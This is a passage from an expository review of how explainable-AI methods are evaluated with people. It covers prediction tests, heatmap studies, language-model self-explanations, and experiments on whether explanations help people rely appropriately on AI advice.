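Understanding, in this sense, is an ability. An applicant who understands the bank's formula can work out how it would score a neighbour, whether or not they feel well informed. What people need to understand depends on what they have to do. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, Stumpf, Teso and Daly contrast a driver, who knows how to operate a car, with a mechanic, who knows how its parts work and can repair it. Similarly, a loan officer may only need to know how to use the model, but a developer needs to know how it works and how to fix it. The seminar's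 participants recommended measuring both how well people think they understand a system and how well they actually understand it, since people who overestimate their understanding may use the system where they shouldn't.

### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017 the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels for evaluating explanations, all of which the bank could use.

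| Level | Who does what | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users do the real task | Loan officers decide applications with and without explanations | Whether explanations improve those decisions |
| Human-grounded | People do a simplified task | Volunteers predict what the bank will decide | Whether people learn something about the model |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody takes part, and software measures a proxy | A program changes the factors an explanation names and checks whether the score moves | Whether explanations have a property such as faithfulness |

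Tests without people are cheap and easy to repeat, so they suit early comparisons between methods. But researchers can use them to draw conclusions about users only if someone has already shown that the property being measured matters to users. Most measures of faithfulness are tests of this kind. NSG is too when language models make the predictions, although it is modeled on a task designed for people.

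### Asking people whether they understand

Questionnaires are the easiest way to involve people. In the literature that Zhang and colleagues review, they mainly cover transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. The psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues developed frequently used scales for trust and for satisfaction with explanations. According to the Dagstuhl report, the trust questionnaire tends to include concepts other than trust, and researchers have paid little attention to scales for perceived understanding. Studies have asked participants how much they agree with statements such as "I can predict how the model will behave". Researchers could check that claim by asking participants to predict the model's behavior.

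Ratings help show whether people would put up with an explanation in daily use. They are weaker evidence of understanding because people tend to overestimate how well they understand things, an effect called the illusion of explanatory depth. Many studies also ask poor questions. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that many studies essentially asked participants whether they thought something was explainable, yes or no. Others had participants compare the new explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

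### Asking people to predict the system

Prediction tests measure understanding more directly. In a forward test, people study some of the model's decisions along with explanations, then predict its decisions on new cases. The bank's volunteers might study ten applicants this way and predict the decision on an eleventh. In a counterfactual test, which Mayne and colleagues gave to language models, people see one decision explained, then predict the decision on an altered version of the same case. The volunteers might read why the bank refused an applicant, then predict the decision if that applicant earned 50,000.

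If volunteers correctly predict 70% of a system's decisions after reading its explanations, that score alone doesn't show that the explanations helped. The volunteers might have done as well after seeing the decisions alone. The study therefore needs a control group that sees the same cases and decisions without explanations.

Explanations can also give the answer away, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a volunteer is predicting the decision on a new applicant and sees SHAP values that bring the score far below the threshold. The volunteer will predict a refusal, even without knowing how the bank treats postcodes. To prevent this, researchers can hide the explanations during a forward test. Counterfactual tests are safer because the explanation concerns the original case, but they can leak too. If the altered applicant has an unflagged postcode, the explanation "An unflagged postcode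 would have secured the loan" gives away the answer.

Another problem is that people can predict an accurate model's labels without thinking about the model. If a model labels 80% of film reviews correctly, somebody who reads the reviews and ignores the model will predict about 80% of its labels. Researchers can remove this advantage by choosing equal numbers of cases that the model gets right and wrong.

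Hase and Bansal (2020) took all these precautions in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, which tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models were small neural networks that judged whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the network's answers on new cases, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the network's answers on altered cases, first without and then with explanations of the originals.

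Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods: LIME, a rule sufficient for the answer, a similar known case, step-by-step edits to the input until the answer changes, and a combination of all four. They estimated the effect of each method for each kind of data and each kind of test, for a total of 20 estimates. Only two showed a clear improvement. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%, and similar cases raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from an average of 63%. Chance alone would produce about one clear result in 20 at the usual threshold. But most estimates had a margin of error of around 10 points, so some of the other methods may have helped moderately.

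Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object to testing the same people first without explanations and then with them, because people may improve through practice. Hase and Bansal's figures give this objection some support. On the counterfactual tests, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 9.5 points with all five explanation methods, as it would with practice. On the forward tests, however, accuracy fell slightly with three of the methods.

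In one example, the network had judged a review of a "bittersweet" film to be positive, and the rule method explained that this word was enough for a positive answer. Students then had to predict the network's answer after "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and other changes were made. The rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help them predict the new answer. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were correct.

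The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The combined explanations were among the highest rated, but did not clearly improve predictions. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −3 and +5 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. Ratings and understanding may still be weakly linked, but a researcher with only the ratings would have learned very little about which explanations worked.

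### What people learn from heatmaps

Colin and colleagues avoided the practice problem by giving each of their 1,150 online participants only one kind of explanation. Three times, participants studied five images with the model's labels and then predicted its labels for seven new images. Some saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. Another group studied with heatmaps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture and were made without using the model. This controlled for the possibility that any heatmap would make people pay more attention.

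The researchers chose three problems. In the first, a model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this. In the second, a model sorted leaves into two plant families that most people can't tell apart. In the third, a model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the images were ones it had misclassified. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three tests for two of the six heatmap methods.

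| Seen during study | Husky or wolf | Plant families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| GradCAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

GradCAM was by far the best method for the wolves, and plain gradients were among the best for the leaves. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, was the only method that clearly helped with both. No method helped with the foxes. A developer who had tested GradCAM only on the wolves would have greatly overestimated how useful it is in general.

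The unrelated heatmaps ruled out the idea that any highlighting helps. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The table supports this less well, because people who saw the unrelated heatmaps did slightly better than the control group on the leaves.

Colin and colleagues measured each method's faithfulness by how far the model's confidence fell when they removed the pixels the method ranked highest. Methods with better scores were, if anything, slightly less useful to people, which is a serious problem for anyone who chooses methods by such scores alone. Faithfulness still matters, but a faithful heatmap can omit what a person needs. Colin and colleagues think this happened with the foxes. A heatmap can show that the model used the ears, but not whether it was detecting pointed ears or round ones. Consistent with this, heatmaps helped least where the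 highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike. This pattern rests on only three problems, which also differed in other ways.

### A formula that people can read

If explanations of complicated models often fail, a simple model might work better. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, like the bank's, of either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and only some participants saw the weights. Everyone saw the same details of the same apartments, and the predictions were nearly always the same, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

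In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict for each apartment before they saw its prediction. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed most accurately. Those who saw all eight weights guessed worst, even though they had a complete and exact description of the model. The weights stayed on the screen, so those who saw two may have needed only rough arithmetic to guess well.

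The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this mistaken price than people who couldn't, even though seeing the weights might be expected to help people notice the mistake. A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole United States, had the same result.

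Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from unusual apartments. In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments nearly eliminated the difference between the groups. People who saw the weights had apparently understood how the model worked but failed to use that knowledge to correct its mistakes on unusual apartments.

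Success on a prediction test therefore doesn't reliably predict success on the task the explanation is meant to help with. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, and found that neither results on simplified tasks nor people's ratings predicted how well people made real decisions with an AI's help. Prediction tests are still the better measure of understanding, but a hospital that wants to know whether explanations improve diagnoses has to measure how accurate the diagnoses are.

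### Predicting a language model

Language models explain themselves in fluent sentences, which encourages readers to generalise. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It said yes, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't.

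To measure how often this happens, Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions related to each explanation. Three online workers who had passed an exam on the task then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. They could use common sense but had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant. The researchers call the share of implied answers that match the model's real answers "precision".

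On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise than an explanation written afterwards. These figures leave out the roughly two in five follow-up questions for which the explanation implied no answer. Precision was higher on a second task, picking the response that people would prefer, but there GPT-4 instead of people predicted the model's answers from its explanations.

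Other workers rated how factually correct and logical the explanations were. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.01), so an explanation that people found convincing was no more likely to help them predict the model. Random disagreement between raters is not enough to explain this result, because different workers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.39.

Chen and colleagues had no group without explanations, so a precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanations helped. Hong and Roth added this comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Their 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to 350 follow-up questions, once seeing only the original question and answer, and once also seeing GPT-4's explanation.

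| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The paper's abstract describes the improvement as consistent, but a gain of 2 points on this many questions could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate.

Some of the questions were so close to the original that people predicted over 80% of the answers without help, which left little room to improve. But explanations also made almost no difference on the questions written by language models, where people predicted only 46% to 58% of the answers without help. The volunteers' comments suggest this was because they did well when an explanation stated a criterion that also settled the new question, but badly when it contained a persuasive detail that didn't settle it.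 For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, averaged over explanations from three models. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, because the two language models could decline to infer an answer, and an explanation may have encouraged them to try. On the questions that people also answered, a language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Results from AI observers, including Mayne and colleagues' NSG scores, may therefore overstate how much explanations help people.

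GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may behave more consistently with their explanations. Mayne and colleagues tested newer models, but only with AI observers.

### How seldom researchers test with people

Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts that mentioned tests, feedback or interviews with people. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had evaluated an explanation method with people.

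This figure is almost certainly too low, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and so missed papers that describe a user study only in the main text. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had evaluated explanations with users. That is nearly 30 times the original figure, though conference papers may not be typical of the field. One in five is the more believable figure for good venues, but it still means that most new methods come with no evidence that they improve anyone's understanding.

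The studies that involve people vary in quality. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many tested students on explanations meant for doctors, pilots or security experts, and some relied on two or three experts. Of the 109 papers that mentioned people but tested nobody, some argued that their method was explainable by design, and others compared their method's output with labels that people had already written.

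### Designing a better study

Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar had a similar complaint about inconsistent methods. One of them, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 properties that researchers proposed to measure, across 160 publications. The seminar's report recommends choosing measures that suit the use, and checking that explanations are faithful and stable before testing them with people. Otherwise, a study may show that people understood an explanation well even though it misdescribes the model.

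In one of the report's sample studies, nurses choose which of ten patients gets the only free bed in intensive care. An AI ranks the patients by urgency and is right in 80% of cases. A control group sees only the ranking. A second group also sees how relevant each measurement was, and a third sees what would have to change for the AI to rank one patient above another. The researchers record whether the nurses choose the right patient, separately for cases where the AI is right and wrong, and afterwards ask how well the nurses think they understand the AI. The design's strengths are that it uses people who would do the job, a realistic task, a control group, and measures of both the nurses' choices and their self-rated understanding.

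In an optional task, the nurses predict how the AI will rank new patients. In the report's version, they see the explanations for those patients while they predict. That would spoil the test, because telling nurses what would have to change for the AI to rank patient B above patient A reveals that it currently ranks A higher. The third group could then outscore the others without having learned anything. The study should hide the explanations during this task, as Colin and colleagues did, and include enough patients whom the AI ranks differently than a nurse would. A fourth group could receive empty explanations, as in the nutrition app study.

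The seminar also advises asking people how confident they are in each answer and analysing each question separately as well as the total. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations seemed to help a little on some kinds of question but not on others, a difference that was not visible in the average. For the nurses, a good total would not be reassuring if all the wrong predictions concerned the same kind of patient.

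## Testing whether explanations help people rely on AI correctly

Understanding an AI system and knowing when to follow it are different skills, as the experiments with apartment prices showed. For example, a nurse who can predict exactly how an AI will rank ten patients may still give a bed to the wrong one because the AI ranked that patient first. Researchers call it appropriate reliance when a person follows an AI that is right and overrides one that is wrong, and overreliance when the person follows one that is wrong.

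### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 100 patients with an AI's help, choosing each time from several possible diseases. The AI is right about 60 of the patients.

| The AI's diagnosis | Doctor accepts it | Doctor switches to the right one | Doctor switches to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (60 patients) | 51 | – | 9 |
| Wrong (40 patients) | 30 | 8 | 2 |

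Studies of reliance report several figures that a table like this can supply:

- *Agreement with correct answers* is the share of the AI's right answers that the person accepts, here 51 of 60, or 85%.
- *Error recovery* is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person replaces with the right one, here 8 of 40, or 20%.
- *False trust* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, here 30 of 81, or 37%.
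- *Complementary performance* means that the pair is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. This doctor ends up with 59 right diagnoses, one fewer than the AI would have managed unaided, so the pair falls short.

False trust can be misleading. If an explanation persuaded the doctor to accept all 60 right diagnoses and the same 30 wrong ones, false trust would fall to 33%, even though the doctor caught no more errors. The share of wrong answers accepted, which is 75% in both cases, is a safer measure of overreliance.

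Agreement and recovery together determine how accurate the pair is:

accuracy = share of AI answers that are right × agreement + share that are wrong × recovery

For the doctor, this gives 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.59. The result also depends heavily on how often the AI is right. Experimenters often make the AI wrong in 40% or 50% of cases so that they have enough errors to study. If an AI is right 95% of the time, recovery hardly affects average accuracy, and an explanation that only makes people follow the AI more often will raise their accuracy. But the hospital presumably keeps a doctor in the process to catch the AI's errors in the other 5% of cases.

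### Explanations against a simple confidence score

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in early experiments where explanations seemed to improve people's decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people follow the AI would therefore have raised their scores. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%, so the most accurate option was to use the AI alone.

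Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. Some people judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, a task the AI got right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from the US law-school admission test, which the AI got right 65% of the time. Each task had its own groups of about 100 people. One group worked alone, one saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted influential words or phrases. For the logic questions, they were short arguments that the researchers adapted from a preparation book or wrote themselves.

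Every group with an AI was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw the words that led to the AI's answer scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the confidence score alone in any of the three tasks. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong on beer reviews and logic questions, people who read an explanation of its answer were less accurate than people who saw only its answer and confidence. On book reviews they were about 5 points more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people found those errors easy to spot and then became wary of the AI.

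The confidence score was hard to improve on because it was so informative. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight errors, and seven were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Anyone who paid attention to the score already knew which of the AI's answers were more likely to be wrong, so a few highlighted words could add little.

Later evidence on human-AI pairs is similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that pairs did worse on average than the better partner alone. The losses came mainly from decision tasks, and pairs tended to gain when the person alone outperformed the AI alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to the pairs' performance.

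### Explanations in fluent sentences

Highlighted words are a crude form of explanation, but a language model can explain its predictions in sentences. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether this helps. They showed 320 people a table of facts about a student or a worker and asked whether the student would pass a course or the worker earned more than a certain amount. Everyone also saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group got no explanation, and the others read one that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

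People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), but the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.44). The researchers also found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, but they had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive, with exaggerated and manipulative language, raised reliance less than the neutral ones did, and people took much longer to decide after reading them. Readers seem to resist obvious attempts to persuade them, so plain, reasonable explanations may be the greater concern.

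Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations and links to sources. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from "Theta", an invented language model whose responses the researchers had prepared using real models. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

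| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Participants who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so participants often already believed the wrong answer. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10 points, but adding an explanation to the sources removed most of that reduction.

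Explanations still raised people's accuracy slightly, and they would have raised it more with a better AI. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, explanations would have raised their accuracy from about 63% to 72%. People would still have been less accurate than Theta alone, but comparing only their accuracy with and without explanations would make the explanations look like a success.

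Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. This result comes from three questions, and the contradictions arose by chance, so those questions may have been unusual in other ways.

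The length of an explanation also affects how much people believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read language models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They generally overestimated it. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then selected explanations whose opening words expressed doubt when the model's internal confidence was low and certainty when it was high. With these explanations, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence evidently contained useful information about their reliability that their usual explanations left out.

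### One task where explanations helped

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports opposite results on two kinds of problem. The first was a visual puzzle, a grid of nine panels with one missing, in which participants chose which of eight options completed the pattern. In a preliminary experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence did not rise until they saw the explanation.

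In the main experiment on puzzles, 100 students worked in five groups of 20, and the AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 53.5%, and people who also read a language model's explanation scored 57.0%. A third group saw how probable the AI considered each option and scored 60.5%. The last two groups differed more in how they handled the AI's errors, with error recovery of 16.2% for explanations and 37.5% for probabilities.

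The first version of the paper concluded that explanations substantially reduce people's ability to recover from errors. A revised version, with a different title, concludes only that no form of support was consistently best, and it reports that the differences in recovery were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The first version also gave the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake. Another weakness is that the researchers chose the ten puzzles separately for each group and showed the groups predictions from different models. The explanation group saw mistakes made by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probability group saw mistakes made by a network built for such puzzles. Some of the gap between the groups may exist because one model's mistakes were easier to notice.

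The second kind of problem was a logic question from the law-school admission test. Eighty students worked in four groups of 20, again with an AI that was right on six questions out of ten.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreement with correct answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
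| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations helped people both accept its right answers and catch its wrong ones, which designers of explanations hope for but seldom achieve. Students who saw the explanations scored 72.5%, well above the AI's own 60%. The experiment can't establish complementary performance, because no group answered the questions alone. But students who saw only the AI's prediction scored 48.5%, so it would be surprising if unaided students had come close to 72.5%.

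With 20 people in a group, the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but a gap of 24 points over the bare prediction is unlikely to be luck. The cause is less clear. Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit from explanations on questions from the same test. Cohen and colleagues reused the expert explanations from that study, which worked much less well than the language model's. One difference is that the expert explanations gave a supporting argument for each answer option, including the wrong ones, while the language model, ChatGPT-5, had been asked for a short comment on every option and how it related to the argument. A participant reading ChatGPT-5's comments may have been able to see that its preferred option fitted the argument badly and another fitted it well.

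### Do reasoning traces create false trust?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied the text that reasoning models write. The 125 participants had finished high school and saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

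The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace (the closest to what commercial products show), an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments, given only the problem and the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference | False trust |
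|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Two-sided argument | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

The paper's figures contradict much of its abstract and introduction. According to the abstract, traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The introduction adds that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. People who saw traces accepted almost exactly as many wrong answers as people without them and about 15 points more of the right ones,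 so they told right from wrong as well as people who saw two-sided arguments. One-sided arguments did raise acceptance of wrong answers, but only by about 4 judgements in 100.

Palod and colleagues suggest that false trust was high among participants who saw no explanations because they knew too little to tell a right answer from a wrong one. But the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so participants in the other groups should have known equally little. If they did better, the extra text most likely helped them.

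The significance tests do not support the abstract's claim either, because they compare each of the other groups only with the group that saw two-sided arguments. People with two-sided arguments made more accurate judgements than people with no explanation (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people with one-sided arguments (p = 0.017). They did not accept significantly fewer wrong answers than people with no explanation (p = 0.156) or people with traces (p = 0.139). To show that traces or one-sided arguments mislead people, the researchers needed to compare those groups with the group that had no explanation, and they report no such test.

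The data support the narrower conclusion that a two-sided argument is safer than a one-sided one. They also give some reason to think that raw traces help people, though each percentage in the table is based on only about 100 judgements by 25 people. Participants' own impressions did not match these results. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 57% for the trace, even though the model that wrote the argument had played no part in reaching that answer.

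### Making the answer cheaper to check

The leading account of why explanations helped with logic questions but not with predictions about students comes from Fok and Weld, who argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, add that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Their participants solved mazes with an AI's help. A hard maze takes a long time to solve, but if the AI marks its route, anyone can see whether it runs through a wall. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze alone, and people also relied on wrong answers less when more money was at stake.

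On this account, many faithful explanations cannot help people decide when to follow the AI. A loan officer who reads that the postcode counted most against an applicant learns something true about the model but nothing about whether the applicant would repay. Conversely, a mathematical proof can help a reader check an answer even if the model found it another way. Checking an answer requires a good justification, which doesn't have to describe what caused the answer.

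The account fits several recent results. Marusich and colleagues' explanations drew on the same table of facts that participants already had, and a description of a student's study habits cannot confirm that the student will pass. Kim and colleagues' links made answers easy to check, since the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When people had sources and a wrong answer but no explanation, only 28% opened a link, but if a little over a third of those people changed their minds as a result, that would account for the whole 10-point fall in acceptance. A self-contradictory explanation is even easier to check, because the reader only has to compare two of its sentences.

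It also plausibly explains the contrast Cohen and colleagues found. A reader can compare a comment on a logic question directly with the text of the question. To check a verbal description of a visual pattern, the reader has to translate it back into shapes and count them, which may be nearly as much work as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues offer a similar explanation but point out that their two experiments also differed in the AI models, the quality of the explanations and how informative the probabilities were.

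Bansal and colleagues' results on logic questions are harder to reconcile with the account. Their explanations were also short texts about a question that people could read, yet they didn't help. A defender could say that an argument for a wrong option is meant to be hard to fault, so it doesn't make checking easier. This is plausible, but it also shows how easily a defender can reinterpret a contrary result to fit the account.

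Palod and colleagues' experiment is a harder test because they chose problems that participants would be unable to check. On this account, explanations should have been useless or harmful. But among people who said they could not solve a problem, those who read the trace judged the answer correctly 58.9% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those who saw only the answer. Among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time, traces raised accuracy slightly more, from 47.4% to 61.7%, and two-sided arguments raised it further. One-sided arguments fit the account best, raising accuracy by about 14 points among people who might have solved the problem and by less than 5 among those who could not. These subgroups are small, and the differences between them may not be real.

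People who can't check an answer may still notice signs that something is wrong. When participants found a trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers, and more than half of the answers with such traces were wrong. A model that can't solve a problem may write a confusing trace, and a reader can notice that without following the physics. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlighted punctuation when it was wrong, would help users in the same way. The checking account therefore describes the most dependable way for an explanation to help, but probably not the only one. Only the maze experiments measured or varied how much effort checking took, so most of the evidence for the account comes from fitting it to existing results.

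### Remedies for overreliance

Several remedies are meant to make people think before they accept an answer. One is a two-sided argument, which also gives reasons to doubt the answer. Two-sided arguments worked better than one-sided ones in Palod and colleagues' study, but Bansal and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between explaining the AI's preferred answer and explaining its two most likely ones. The quality of the doubts may matter. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the AI had correctly solved an integral, and the argument against its answer listed only mistakes that somebody might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. Doubts of this kind apply equally well to right and wrong answers, so they can make people more cautious without helping them tell the two apart.

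Another approach is to make people decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would probably remove the most effective ones.

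People who decide first have their own answer to compare with the AI's. In Cohen and colleagues' preliminary experiment, if the AI disagreed with a student's first answer, students switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% of the time when they were most confident. This makes sense only if confident people tend to be right. Someone who is confidently wrong may reject good advice, and students working alone got these puzzles wrong more than half the time.

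A system can also vary its explanations with the situation. Bansal and colleagues explained only the AI's preferred answer when the AI was confident, and added the case for the alternative when it was not. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Once they doubted the AI, they still had to find the right answer themselves, and the explanation may not have helped. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, adapted explanations to the user's trust instead. Their assistant gave supporting reasons when trust was low and opposing reasons when it was high, which reduced inappropriate reliance among laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. A system would need a good way to estimate a user's trust from moment to moment to use this method outside an experiment.

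The simplest remedy is to show how likely the AI is to be right. This works only if the stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when it is not. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the label matched it (high when right or low when wrong), but by only 2 points on the seven where the label was the wrong way round.

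The 20-point gain overstates what real confidence scores can do, because the matching labels were never wrong. Even a calibrated system is wrong on one in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The other half of the result is more realistic and more worrying. People kept using the high and low labels even though these were almost useless over the whole session, being right eight times and misleading seven times. When the AI gave wrong advice with high confidence, people's accuracy fell sharply.

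Cohen and colleagues' law-school experiment shows that this can happen with a real model. ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers, and people who saw its probabilities did no better than people who saw only its answer. The researchers had asked the model for these probabilities rather than measuring how often it was right.

Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the AI's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. People learned to doubt the low-confidence answers as a group but could not tell which of them were wrong. To make better decisions with even a calibrated score, people have to know something the AI doesn't or have a way to check its answers.

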